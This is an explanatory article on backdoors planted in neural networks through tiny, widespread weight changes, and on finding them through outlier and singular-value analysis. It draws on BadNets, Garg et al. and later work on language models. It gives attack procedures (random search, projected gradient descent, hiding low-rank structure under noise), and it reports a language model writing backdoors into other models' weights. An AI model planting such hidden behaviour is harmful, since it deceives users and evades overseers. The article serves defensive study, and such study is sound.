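# Backdoors planted by small changes to many neural network weights, and their detection through outlier analysis

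## What does it mean to plant a backdoor in a model's weights?

A backdoor in a neural network is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. On all other inputs, the network works as its users expect. An attacker can create a backdoor during training or add one to a trained network by editing its weights, the numbers that determine what the network computes. Large models have billions of weights. Someone who inspects them may notice a few large changes, but if the attacker changes a great many weights by a tiny amount each, every change looks like the rounding error and training noise found in any model. Outlier analysis, which searches for numbers that lie far from the rest, is an obvious way to look for a few large edits, but it is much harder to say whether it can also find a great many tiny ones.

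### Weights, layers and predictions

A network that sorts images into classes takes in an image as a list of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors of this sort, write the work of one layer as

aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ)

Here aᵢ₋₁ is the list of numbers arriving from the previous layer, wᵢ is a matrix (a rectangular table) of weights, bᵢ is a list of offsets called biases, and φ is a simple function applied to each number separately, often one that replaces negative values with zero. Each output of the layer is φ applied to a weighted sum of the inputs plus an offset. Training adjusts the weights and biases until the network's answers on labelled examples are mostly right. After that they stay fixed, and whoever publishes the model publishes them as a file.

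The last layer produces one raw score for each class, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Softmax preserves order, so this is always the class with the highest logit. If "stop sign" has a logit of 4.1 and "speed limit" has one of 2.6, the model predicts "stop sign", and an attacker who wants it to predict "speed limit" only has to overcome the difference of 1.5. Text models work the same way after converting words into lists of numbers. In a language model, the classes are the possible next words or word fragments.

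### What a backdoor does

For their best-known example, Gu and colleagues trained a detector of US traffic signs to treat a yellow square, about the size of a Post-it note, as a trigger. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square on them as speed-limit signs. When the researchers photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

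Garg, Kumar and colleagues (2020) first posed the problem of planting a backdoor under a strict limit on how much any weight may change, in *Can Adversarial Weight Perturbations Inject Neural Backdoors?* In their text example, adding the word "trigger" to the start of a movie review was meant to make a classifier label the review positive, however negative the rest of it was. One of their classifiers labelled 80.78% of ordinary reviews correctly before the attack and 77.60% after it. When the trigger was added, the attacked classifier labelled 99.15% of reviews positive.

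The attacker needs the backdoored model to have both high clean accuracy and a high attack success rate. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger, and attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

Even a model without a backdoor has an attack success rate of about 50% on a two-class task and about 10% on a ten-class one, because Garg and colleagues add the trigger to every test input, including those that already belong to the attacker's chosen class. When they allowed only the smallest weight changes, one review classifier reached 52.05%, barely distinguishable from having no backdoor.

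The altered model passes the usual check because its clean accuracy is high. The user whom Gu and colleagues describe tests a model on a private set of examples and accepts it if its accuracy reaches some target. Those examples do not contain the trigger, so the test cannot reveal the backdoor. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards institute NIST, that the trigger also has to be rare in normal use, because a common one would spoil the model's everyday performance and make users suspicious.

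### The attacker and the defender

Training a large model is expensive, so many users download one instead. Garg and colleagues describe an attacker who alters the weights in a copy of a public model, then either posts the result on a phishing site or breaks into the server that hosts the original. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes an even simpler route, in which the attacker downloads a model from a public repository such as Hugging Face, trains the backdoor into it, and uploads it again under a similar name.

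How often this happens is unclear. TrojAI's researchers ran their detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. Reese and colleagues do not take this as a guarantee of safety. The result is also weak reassurance because a search can only rule out backdoors that its detectors can find.

The attacker can change the weights but not the architecture, meaning the number, size and arrangement of the layers. The easiest way to build a backdoor would be to attach a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output, but a user who knows the published design would notice the extra part. The attacker therefore has to build the trigger detector by changing the existing weights.

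The defender has the suspect file and can read every weight in it, which is called white-box access. (NIST's taxonomy uses the term to describe what an attacker knows, but it suits a defender equally well.) The defender may also have some clean data, which will normally lack triggered examples because the trigger is secret. Some defenders also have a reference model, a trusted copy of the model the attacker started from, and can subtract one set of weights from the other. The weight difference, written ΔW, is zero wherever the attacker left the weights unchanged. Without a reference model, the defender cannot tell from a weight's value alone whether 0.031 should have been 0.029.

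### Two attacks that resemble it

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks partly by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls some of the training data, and the victim unwittingly trains the backdoor into the model. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters (its weights and biases). Planting a backdoor in finished weights is model poisoning, even if the attacker uses poisoned data to do it. Garg and colleagues, for instance, train on triggered copies of ordinary examples to work out which way to move the weights, but those copies never leave the attacker's machine. The original model's training data is clean, so a defender who screens it won't find the attack.

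An adversarial example is an input that someone has modified so that a model nobody has tampered with gets it wrong. Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in an untampered model. The attacker has to search for a pattern that exploits the bug. Someone who plants a backdoor can choose almost any pattern, including an inconspicuous one, but has to change the weights first and the input later.

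Reese and colleagues note that a patch that reliably flips a model's answer may be either a planted trigger or an adversarial example, and that ordinary misclassification caused false alarms throughout the TrojAI programme. Odd behaviour therefore does not prove tampering, which is one reason to examine the weights themselves.

### How large is a change?

Suppose a model has four weights: 0.8, −0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. An attacker could make a sparse edit by adding 0.2 to only the third weight, or a dense edit by adding 0.1 to all four.

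| Measure | Sparse edit | Dense change |
|---|---|---|
| Weight difference ΔW | (0, 0, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) |
| ℓ0: how many weights moved | 1 | 4 |
| ℓ∞: the largest single move | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| ℓ2: the total size | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| ℓ2 relative to the original weights | 20% | 20% |

The ℓ2 size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared moves, which for the dense change is √(4 × 0.01) = 0.2. This is 20% of the original weights' ℓ2 size, which is exactly 1. The sparse change has the same ℓ2 size, but the dense change moves each weight by at most half of the sparse change's largest move.

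The gap between an edit's ℓ2 and ℓ∞ sizes widens quickly in larger models, because moving n weights by ε each gives an ℓ2 size of ε√n but an ℓ∞ size of only ε. Moving a million weights by 0.001 each gives an ℓ2 size of 1. A sparse edit that changes only one weight has to move it by 1, a thousand times as far, to reach the same ℓ2 size. An attack's perturbation budget, also written ε, caps the ℓ∞ size, so no single weight may move further than ε.

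The relative size of a change depends heavily on how it is measured. Garg and colleagues planted a backdoor in a 56-layer image classifier with a budget of 0.005. The largest change to any single weight was 0.22% of the largest original weight, but the ℓ2 norm of the whole change was 5.65% of the ℓ2 norm of the original weights. Most weights in a network are far smaller than the largest one, so a change that is negligible relative to the largest weight can be substantial relative to a typical one.

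### Rank and singular values

The measures above treat ΔW as a list, but the weights in a real layer form a matrix, and their arrangement matters. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns in its rows. If the four dense moves are arranged in a square with rows (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), the second row repeats the first, so the rank is 1. If the second row is (0.1, −0.1) instead, neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2. All the measures in the table are the same for both matrices.

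Singular value decomposition splits any matrix into pieces of rank 1, each with a singular value that measures its strength. The largest singular value is also the most by which the matrix can stretch any input. The matrix with identical rows has singular values of 0.2 and 0, so a single pattern holds all of the change. The one with the reversed sign has two singular values of 0.141, so two patterns share the change equally. In both cases the squares of the singular values add up to 0.04, which is the square of the ℓ2 size.

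Noise makes exact rank 1 uncommon, so analysts also use the stable rank, which is the squared ℓ2 size divided by the square of the largest singular value. The stable rank is 1 for the first matrix and 2 for the second.

If every weight in a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns changes by 0.001 with the same sign, the largest singular value of the change is 1. If the signs are random, it is only about 0.06. A dense change can therefore look like noise in the individual weights and still stand out as a single strong pattern when the whole matrix is examined.

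### Two tests for outliers

The z-score of a value is its distance from the mean divided by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. Suppose a defender computes one statistic for each of a model's ten classes and gets 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 and 20. The mean is 11 and the standard deviation is 3.19, so 20 has a z-score of (20 − 11) / 3.19 = 2.8. A common rule is to flag scores above 3, so the defender would not flag the 20.

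The suspicious value passes because it raises the mean and inflates the standard deviation used to calculate its own z-score. With ten values, no z-score calculated this way can exceed 3, however extreme the outlier.

The median absolute deviation (MAD) test avoids this by using medians, which one extreme value barely affects. The median of the ten values is 10. Their distances from it are 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 10, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 1. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The value 20 is 10 away from the median, so its score is 10 / 1.4826 = 6.7, far above the cut-off.

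Any cut-off for flagging a model is a trade-off between missing backdoors and raising false alarms. A detector's distinguishing advantage is the share of tampered models it flags minus the share of clean models it flags, so random guessing gives an advantage of zero.

Neither test is much use on individual weights when the change is dense. If a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.05, moving one of them by 0.005 shifts its z-score by only 0.1. In a layer of a million weights that follow a bell curve, about 2,700 have z-scores above 3 or below -3 by chance. A defender looking for a dense change has to combine the weights of a row, layer, class or whole model into one statistic and compare it with the same statistic for other rows, layers, classes or models.

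## How are small changes that plant a backdoor found?

To plant a backdoor in a trained network, an attacker has to find weight changes that make the network respond to a trigger without changing its other answers. Dumford and Scheirer (2018), in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, searched for such changes by trial and error, adding noise to some of a network's weights, testing the result and keeping the best version. Garg and colleagues (2020) instead calculated which way to move each weight and limited how far it could move.

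### Random search

Dumford and Scheirer modelled their attack on rootkits, programs that an intruder hides in a computer to keep privileged access to it. In their scenario, an intruder has already broken into a machine that runs a face-recognition system and wants the system to mistake him for a particular authorised user. He can't edit the camera's picture, so he edits the network instead, and his own face serves as the trigger rather than a patch or a word.

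The search goes as follows:

1. Choose a layer, and pick some of its weights at random.
2. Add a random number to each of those weights. No weight may move by more than the size of the layer's largest original weight.
3. Run the altered network on a set of test photographs. Record how often it accepts the impostor as the target, and how accurate it is on everyone else.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several times. Among the versions that lose less than 1.5 percentage points of accuracy, keep the one that accepts the impostor most often.
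5. Pick a new set of weights and continue from the version just kept.

The attacker needs no training data and no knowledge of why a change works, only enough photographs to score each attempt.

The first trial used a network that had to accept the handwritten digits 0 to 4 and reject 5 to 9. The attack was to make it accept a digit it should reject. This worked to some degree for almost every combination of digit and layer, though each experiment took about 1,000 attempts and several hours. Altering 1% to 5% of a layer's weights worked much better than altering more.

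Dumford and Scheirer's face-recognition experiment used ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, already trained on a large collection of faces. The network turns each photograph into a list of 2,048 numbers. The system stored an average list for each of 500 people and accepted a new photograph if its list pointed in nearly the same direction as the average for the person it was claimed to show. Before the attack, the system was right 88.7% of the time. The researchers altered 1% of the first layer's weights at a time and made 300 to 400 attempts for each of 150 pairs of impostor and target.

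A result counted as "plausible" if the altered network accepted the impostor more than 15% of the time and its accuracy on all other inputs stayed within 1.5 points of the original. The search achieved this for 38% of the pairs. For 15% of the pairs, it met the stricter standard of "successful", which required an acceptance rate of at least 40%. A few networks accepted the impostor about 75% of the time.

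About three pairs in five therefore missed even the lower threshold, although a couple of hundred attempts took 12 to 18 hours on graphics processors. Dumford and Scheirer are confident that an attacker could make any pair work by adjusting the settings, but did not demonstrate it. They also do not mention using separate photographs for the final measurement. If they scored the best attempts on the same photographs they had used to choose them, the published rates are somewhat too high, because the best of several hundred attempts will owe part of its score to luck.

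These changes are noise, but they affect few weights and are not especially small. In a standard ResNet-50, which has more than 23 million weights, changing 1% of the first layer alters about 94 of that layer's 9,408 weights. Later rounds change different weights in the same layer. When the researchers altered a larger fraction, the network's behaviour changed too much, and when they altered a smaller one, the effect was too weak.

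Geometry may explain why random search works poorly for dense changes. Suppose only one direction of change would build the backdoor. If the attacker changes n weights at random, the part of the change along that direction is typically about 1/√n of its total length, or about 10% for 94 weights and 1% for all 9,408. The rest does nothing for the backdoor and may damage the network's other answers. An attacker who wants to use every weight therefore needs to know which way to change each one.

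### Following the gradient

The gradient gives, for every weight, the rate at which some measure of error changes as the weight increases. Software can calculate it for all the weights in one backward pass through the network. Gradient descent, the usual way of training a network, moves each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, then recalculates the gradient and repeats.

The measure of error is called the loss, and Garg and colleagues built theirs from two parts. Write M for the original model, M′ for the altered one and y_T for the class the attacker wants. For an input x, the loss is

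L(x) = L_C(M′(x), y_T) if x contains the trigger

L(x) = λ · L_C(M′(x), M(x)) if it does not

L_C is the cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the altered model M′ gives to the desired answer. If M′ gives the attacker's class a probability of 10% on a triggered image, the loss is 2.30, and at 90% it is 0.11.

The attacker wants to copy the original model's behaviour on inputs without the trigger, so the desired answer for those inputs is whatever the original model predicted, even if that was wrong. The attacker starts from the original weights and adds one triggered copy of every training example, so half of the data is used to train the backdoor and half to preserve the old behaviour. Garg and colleagues assume that the attacker has the original training data, a stronger assumption than random search requires.

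The number λ sets the size of the penalty for departing from the original model's predictions. The researchers varied it from 0.001 to 1,000 on a movie-review classifier. As λ rose, clean accuracy approached the original model's and the attack success rate fell. They used λ = 1 in their main experiments.

### Keeping every weight within the limit

Nothing in this loss stops a weight from moving a long way. Garg and colleagues therefore add a second operation, the projection, after each gradient step. If a weight has moved further than ε from its original value, the projection puts it back at the nearest permitted value. For a weight w that started at w₀, with gradient g and step size η, one full step is

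w ← the value nearest to w − ηg that lies between w₀ − ε and w₀ + ε

The table follows three invented weights through one step with ε = 0.005 and η = 0.01.

| | Weight A | Weight B | Weight C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 0.031 | −0.020 | 0.005 |
| Permitted range | 0.026 to 0.036 | −0.025 to −0.015 | 0.000 to 0.010 |
| Value before this step | 0.034 | −0.021 | 0.010 |
| Gradient | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
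| After the gradient step | 0.038 | −0.022 | 0.008 |
| After the projection | 0.036 | −0.022 | 0.008 |

Weight A moves past the edge of its range, so the projection returns it to the edge. Weight B stays within its range, so the projection doesn't change it. Weight C was already at its upper limit, but the new gradient moves it below that limit.

Weight A has now changed as much as the limit allows in the direction the attacker wants. If the backdoor is still too weak, the attacker must change weights that have not reached the limit. The backdoor therefore relies less on a few influential weights and more on many others.

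The combination is called projected gradient descent. Researchers already used it to make adversarial examples, limiting how much each pixel of an image could change, and Garg and colleagues applied it to weights. They limited how much each weight could change partly because rounding a model to lower numerical precision also shifts every weight slightly.

### What a tight limit costs

The image experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The trigger was a black 5 × 5 pixel square in the lower right corner, and the attacker's class was "dog". The results below are for ResNet-20, a 20-layer classifier with a clean accuracy of 91.48% before the attack.

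| Limit ε | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate | Largest change, relative to the largest weight | ℓ2 size of the change, relative to the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 86.82% | 18.11% | 0.09% | 1.76% |
| 0.005 | 87.27% | 90.62% | 0.23% | 4.20% |
| 0.01 | 89.76% | 99.78% | 0.46% | 6.88% |
| 0.02 | 90.03% | 99.95% | 0.91% | 8.69% |
| No limit | 90.21% | 99.98% | 2.19% | 9.14% |

At ε = 0.002 the attack fails, with a success rate only eight points above the 10% that a model without a backdoor would show, and clean accuracy drops by 4.7 points. Raising ε to 0.005 produces a working backdoor, but clean accuracy hardly recovers until ε reaches 0.01. Garg and colleagues suggest that when the weights can change only slightly, training strengthens the backdoor but lowers clean accuracy, and that a looser limit allows for both the backdoor and clean accuracy.

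The accuracy loss at ε = 0.01 is 1.7 points, or 172 extra errors on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A user who had those images and knew the original model's score could notice the difference. Noticing it with 500 private examples would be much harder, because chance typically shifts a score of about 90% by 1.3 points. Only part of the loss comes from the limit, since clean accuracy fell by 1.3 points even without one.

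For text, the researchers attacked a word-CNN, a classifier that looks for telling patterns in short runs of words. Its clean accuracy on movie reviews was 79.96% before the attack. At ε = 0.005, clean accuracy fell to 72.76% and the attack success rate was 72.08%, compared with the 50% expected without a backdoor. At ε = 0.01, clean accuracy was 75.77% and the success rate was 92.48%. At ε = 0.1, the success rate reached 100% and clean accuracy recovered to 78.87%.

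The effect on clean accuracy depends on the task, however. When the same kind of classifier separated subjective sentences from objective ones, an attack at ε = 0.01 succeeded on every triggered input, and clean accuracy rose slightly, from 88.01% to 88.49%. Garg and colleagues think the extra training examples may have helped.

Deeper image networks were easier to attack under the tightest limit. At ε = 0.002, the attack success rate was 18% for the 20-layer network, 37% for a 32-layer one and 75% for a 56-layer one. The deeper networks also have more weights, so the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of size.

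### Are the changes really small?

Limiting how far each weight can move flattens the overall change more than it shrinks it. In ResNet-20 at ε = 0.01, no weight moved by more than 0.46% of the largest weight, which is about a fifth of the largest move without a limit. The ℓ2 size of the whole change fell by only a quarter, from 9.14% to 6.88% of that of the original weights. At ε = 0.02, the largest move fell by more than half and the overall change by just 5%.

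A limit on how much each weight can change does not guarantee that the changes are spread across many weights. Comparing the ℓ1 size of the change (the sum of the absolute changes to the weights) with its ℓ2 size helps to show this. For ResNet-20 at ε = 0.01, the change had 9.19% of the ℓ1 size of the original weights and 6.88% of their ℓ2 size. The higher share in ℓ1 means that the changes were spread more evenly across the model than the original weights' magnitudes were. For the word-CNN on movie reviews, attacked under the same ε, the shares were 0.16% in ℓ1 and 0.54% in ℓ2, so the change was concentrated in a smaller part of the model.

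Ordinary gradient descent that starts from a trained model tends to find a backdoor nearby even without a limit on the size of the change, so the limit is not the main reason the altered model stays close to the original. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *How to Inject Backdoors with Better Consistency*, planted backdoors in a 34-layer image classifier with no such limit. When they started from the trained weights and used only 640 images, the backdoor succeeded 97.63% of the time and the ℓ2 size of the change was 1.5. With the full training set, the size was 2.1. When they trained a backdoored model from random starting weights, it ended up 44.1 away from the clean one.

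Zhang and colleagues also give evidence that an attacker doesn't need all the original training data. When they planted a backdoor using only 640 images, accuracy on clean images fell from 94.72% to 93.58%. They avoided most of that loss by penalising changes to the model's logits on clean images, a technique they call logit anchoring.

Neither of the two founding papers tested a detector. Dumford and Scheirer suggested checking the model file against a known hash, a short digital fingerprint, but left reliable detection as an open question. Garg and colleagues argued that rounding errors could hide the changes but left defences to future work, so their claim that such backdoors are hard to detect was a conjecture. Zhang and colleagues tested two detectors, one of which exposed a backdoored model trained from scratch but missed those tuned from a clean model. Both detectors examined how the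 model responded to inputs, so little can be inferred from these results about what inspecting the weights would find.

### Larger models

The image classifiers that Garg and colleagues attacked have fewer than a million weights each. Researchers have since applied projection onto a separate range for each weight to large language models, but for a different purpose. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) uses it to hide malicious behaviour until someone compresses the model by rounding its weights, and *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) follows the same procedure. Compression activates the behaviour in both attacks, so the user's input doesn't need to contain a trigger.

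Mendoza-Smith (2026), in *A Useful Weight Repair Can Carry a Second Behaviour in the Same*, came closer to the original attack. Mendoza-Smith started with a published repair that makes Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with about 800 million weights, better at mathematics. He or she then used projected optimisation to add a harmless backdoor that makes the model begin its reply with a set phrase when the prompt ends with a particular tag. The phrase appeared on 268 of 283 prompts with the tag and on none of the same prompts without it. The model scored 50.5% on a standard mathematics test with the backdoor and 51.5% with the repair alone.

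This attack limits the ℓ2 size of the whole change instead of how far each weight moves. The edit is sparse because it touches only the 130,188 weights that the repair had already altered, about 0.016% of the model. A tight limit was a problem here too. Mendoza-Smith could not find a change that met all the aims within half the ℓ2 size of the repair, and the final change was 1.11 times that size.

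In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) used gradients to attack 18 models with between 124 million and 31.3 billion weights. The results varied with the model and settings. After 332 seconds of optimisation, altering about 0.0002% of Phi-2's 2.78 billion weights was enough to make it produce the target text. These edits are even sparser than Mendoza-Smith's.

Dense changes also work in language models, at least when the attacker concentrates on one part of the network. In *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked a language model to write backdoors directly into the weights of three others, each with between 0.8 billion and 3 billion weights, without access to gradients. Across 18 sessions, the mean attack success rate was 99.2%, and clean accuracy rose by an average of 0.29 points. In 17 of the sessions, the model made a dense change, usually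 to a single matrix near the end of the network.

One of those changes altered 22.47 million of a matrix's 22.54 million weights, yet its ℓ2 size was only 0.54% of the matrix's own. The figure was below 1% in ten of the 17 dense cases. It was much higher for ResNet-20, at 6.88%, but that percentage covers a whole network, while these each cover one matrix in an otherwise unchanged model. The dense changes were also rank-1 updates, meaning that every row of the change to a matrix is a multiple of the same vector. The method in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) instead makes a dense change by adding Gaussian noise to the weights to mask a sparse planted signal.

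None of the studies by Mendoza-Smith, Tanveer, or Liu and colleagues capped the change to every weight in a language model and measured how the backdoor's success rises with that cap. The best evidence on this relationship still comes from the small classifiers of 2020. Those results suggest that larger models might need even smaller changes per weight, but three networks of the same family are weak evidence for extending the trend to models with billions of weights.

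Random search has also come back into use for benign purposes. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added random noise to all the weights of language models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In larger models, a larger share of the random changes improved performance on a given task. They kept the best of several thousand randomly changed models, combined their answers by vote, and matched standard training methods on many tasks. This is the same guess-and-test principle used in 2018, except that the noise changes every weight.

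An attacker may not be able to find a backdoor this way. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models with 300 random changes at several noise levels. In 12 of the models, it found improvements on school mathematics problems that held up on new questions. It also searched for nine behaviours, after measuring how wide a region of weight changes would produce each one. The search did not find the three behaviours with the narrowest regions in any model. A backdoor has to respond to one trigger and ignore almost everything else, so its region may well be narrow too, but neither study searched for a backdoor.

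## Why can changes so small redirect a model's output?

A logit is a sum with one term for each input feature, so thousands of tiny weight changes can change it a lot if they all move the sum in the same direction. For example, an output might depend on 10,000 features, each either +1 or −1, through weights with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.01. Its logit on a random input is typically about 1 away from zero. An attacker wants to raise that logit by 5 on one triggered input.

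The attacker adds 0.0005 to every weight whose feature is +1 in the triggered input and subtracts 0.0005 from every weight whose feature is −1. Each of the 10,000 terms then grows by 0.0005, so the logit rises by 5. To get the same rise from one weight, the attacker would have to change that weight by 5.

| | Dense change | One-weight edit |
|---|---|---|
| Largest move | 0.0005 | 5 |
| Largest move, in standard deviations | 0.05 | 500 |
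| Sum of all moves, ignoring signs (ℓ1) | 5 | 5 |
| ℓ2 size | 0.05 | 5 |
| Effect on the triggered input | +5 | +5 |
| Typical effect on a random clean input | 0.05 up or down | 5 up or down |

In the last row, the input is a random clean one, which agrees with the triggered input on about half of its features. The effects of the small changes therefore nearly all cancel, leaving a typical shift of 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05. The one-weight edit has no other changes to offset it, so it moves every clean logit by 5 in one direction or the other, which would wreck the model's ordinary behaviour.

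Real clean inputs are not random, however. One that matches the triggered input on 60% of its features shifts by 1, twenty times the typical shift for a random input. The attacker therefore needs a trigger that gives an input features unlike those of ordinary inputs at the layer being changed.

### The smallest change that works

Write x for the triggered input, δ for the change to the weights and c for the rise the attacker wants. The attacker needs δ · x = c, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Any δ splits into a part that points along x and a part at right angles to it. The part at right angles adds to the size of δ but contributes nothing to δ · x, so the smallest change leaves it out:

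δ = c x / ‖x‖²

The ℓ2 size of this change is c / ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the ℓ2 size of the input. In the example, ‖x‖ is √10,000 = 100, so the change has size 5 / 100 = 0.05. The change in the table has the same size, so it is the smallest possible in ℓ2. It is also the smallest in ℓ∞, because 10,000 terms that each grow by less than 0.0005 can't add up to 5.

With n features of this kind, each weight needs to move only c/n. Wider layers usually have smaller weights, which keep the logits in the same range. If the weights' standard deviation is 1/√n, the move is c/√n standard deviations, which is 5% of a standard deviation for 10,000 features and 0.5% for a million. This suggests that wider models need smaller changes per weight, but it doesn't explain why Garg and colleagues' deeper classifiers were easier to attack under a tight limit.

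### A layer inside a deep network

Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, extend the formula to a whole weight matrix W anywhere in a network, and to several inputs at once. Let R be the matrix of numbers arriving at the layer, with one column for each input. The layer currently turns R into Z = WR. Let Z̃ be what the layer would have to produce instead for the later layers to arrive at the attacker's chosen logits. The smallest change to W, measured in ℓ2, is

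ΔW = (Z̃ − Z) R⁺

R⁺ is the pseudoinverse of R, a substitute for the inverse that exists even when R has no exact inverse. For a single input r, R⁺ is r written as a row and divided by ‖r‖², so the formula reduces to the one above. As in the earlier proof, any other change that has the desired effect equals this one plus a part that maps every column of R to zero, and that part only makes the change larger.

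The factor Z̃ − Z is the distance the layer's output has to move. This distance tends to be short when the current output is close to one that the later layers would assign to another class.

R⁺ depends on the earlier layers, and it is large when the attacker has to separate inputs that are nearly alike when they reach the layer. Suppose that in the 10,000-feature example the trigger flips only 100 features of a clean input, and the attacker wants the logit to rise by 5 with the trigger and stay unchanged without it. The smallest change then moves the weights of the 100 flipped features by 0.025 each, or 2.5 standard deviations, and all the others by 0.00025. Its ℓ2 size is 0.25, five times the original figure. If the trigger flips 5,000 features, the size returns to 0.05, with every weight moving by 0.0005.

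The change can therefore consist of tiny, evenly spread weight adjustments only where the trigger affects many features. A small patch alters few pixels, but later layers mix those pixels with others, so the patch can affect far more features deeper in the network. If two inputs are identical when they reach the layer being changed, no change to that layer can make the network treat them differently, and the formula gives only the best compromise.

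Evans and Tanner tested the formula on a five-layer network that sorted points on a plane into four classes. For one point, they calculated the smallest change to each layer that could flip its class, then searched for such changes using gradient descent with a penalty on size. The calculated minimum ranged from 0.104 in the fourth layer to 0.421 in the first. Every search that flipped the class ended above the minimum, and the closest ended at 0.110, against a minimum of 0.104.

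### What the formula assumes

The calculation works backwards from the new logits to the layer's output, so the later layers must be invertible, at least near the current point. Many real networks don't meet this condition. The ReLU function replaces every negative value with zero, which destroys the information needed to go back. The formula still holds if all the values stay positive. Pooling, which replaces a block of values with their maximum or average, has no unique inverse either. Evans and Tanner show that filling the block with the pooled value still gives a change that works, but perhaps not the smallest one.

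The formula also gives the change needed to produce one exact set of logits. An attacker only needs the wrong class to have the highest logit, and outside the last layer a smaller change may be enough for that.

The formula covers one layer at a time, and there is no comparable formula for several layers. But letting an attacker change more layers can never increase the total change needed, since the attacker can leave the extra layers alone. In a ten-layer network without activation functions, Evans and Tanner changed the class of a single training point and found that the total change shrank as they let more layers vary. Spreading a change over the whole network, as Garg and colleagues did, therefore reduces its total size as well as avoiding conspicuous edits.

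Evans and Tanner replaced the later layers of the language model Phi-2 with a straight-line approximation and estimated that late layers, such as layer 30 of 32, need smaller changes than early ones. This is consistent with most sessions run by Liu and colleagues, in which the language model that chose the edits changed a matrix near the end of the network, though those sessions used different models.

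### A lower limit for any network

Evans and Tanner also give a cruder result that needs no inverse and applies to changes in any number of layers. It uses the margin γ, the gap between the correct class's logit and the next highest. Let L be the most that the logits for a given input can move, in ℓ2, for each unit of ℓ2 change in the weights. Mathematicians call such a number a Lipschitz constant. No change can flip the input's class unless its size is at least

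γ / (√2 · L)

The √2 appears because the smallest weight change that closes a gap between two logits raises one and lowers the other by half the gap each. In the 10,000-feature example, an attacker who could edit the weights of both competing outputs would raise one logit and lower the other by 2.5 each. The total weight change would be 0.035, exactly the limit for γ = 5 and L = 100, instead of 0.05.

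In real networks, the change needed to flip the class can be much larger than the limit. Evans and Tanner measured a margin of 2.55 and an L of about 564 for one image in an 18-layer image classifier, so no change smaller than 0.0032 could flip its class. They then pruned the network, setting its smallest weights to zero. Pruning 10% of the weights made a change of 0.0020, below the limit, and the class stayed the same. The class first flipped when they had pruned 17%, a change of 0.0914, nearly 29 times the limit.

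The 10% threshold for this image is better read as an estimate, although Evans and Tanner call it provable. The proof needs an L that holds for every change of the relevant size, but they estimated L from tiny changes to one set of weights. The threshold also applies only to that image. To rule out a backdoor, a defender would need a limit for every possible triggered input.

### Noise in the entries, structure in the matrix

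If the attacker wants new outputs for only k inputs and the old outputs for all the rest, Z̃ − Z is zero in all but k columns. By the formula for ΔW, the rank of ΔW is then at most k, which matters for detection. For a single triggered input, the rank is 1.

If the layer in the example has 1,000 outputs, an attacker can raise some of them by 5 on the triggered input and lower the others by 5 by moving each of the 10 million weights up or down by 0.0005. If the triggered input's features are a random mix of +1 and −1, the signs of the changes along any row look random. But the largest singular value of the whole change is 1.58, about 24 times what truly random signs would give.

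A useful backdoor has to work on thousands of triggered inputs, so the limit of k alone doesn't guarantee that ΔW has low rank. Evans and Tanner point out that ΔW will still have approximately low rank if the layer's inputs are mostly combinations of a few patterns. Triggered inputs share at least the trigger. Liu and colleagues' rank-1 edits show that such simple changes can produce a working backdoor in a language model.

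The smallest change is low-rank, but an attacker can make a larger one and hide the low-rank structure under dither. Even without dither, the structure is in ΔW, the change to the weights, which a defender cannot calculate without a reference model.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

Users often change a model's weights themselves when they compress it to run faster. Evans and Tanner used their theory to study backdoors that stay dormant until the model is compressed. They did not limit how much the attacker could change the weights, so the small change here is the user's compression.

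The researchers continued training a clean image classifier with a two-part loss. One part rewarded correct answers from the full model, even on images with the trigger, a white square in the corner. The other rewarded the attacker's chosen answer on triggered images after low-rank compression, which keeps only a matrix's largest singular values. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, which have ten classes, compression reduced the final matrix from rank 10 to rank 8.

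| CIFAR-10 classifier | Clean accuracy, full | Attack success rate, full | Clean accuracy, rank 8 | Attack success rate, rank 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 85.9% | 10.1% | 85.1% | 96.2% |
| ResNet18 | 93.7% | 10.0% | 93.3% | 98.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 92.4% | 10.3% | 91.6% | 98.1% |

The uncompressed models' attack success rates are at the 10% baseline for ten classes. Compression removes components that counteract the trigger. For one triggered image, the correct class led by 8.21 in the full ResNet18, but dropping the weakest of the ten singular values cut that lead by 16.74, so the model chose another class. For a clean image, the same step cut a lead of 19.24 by only 4.34.

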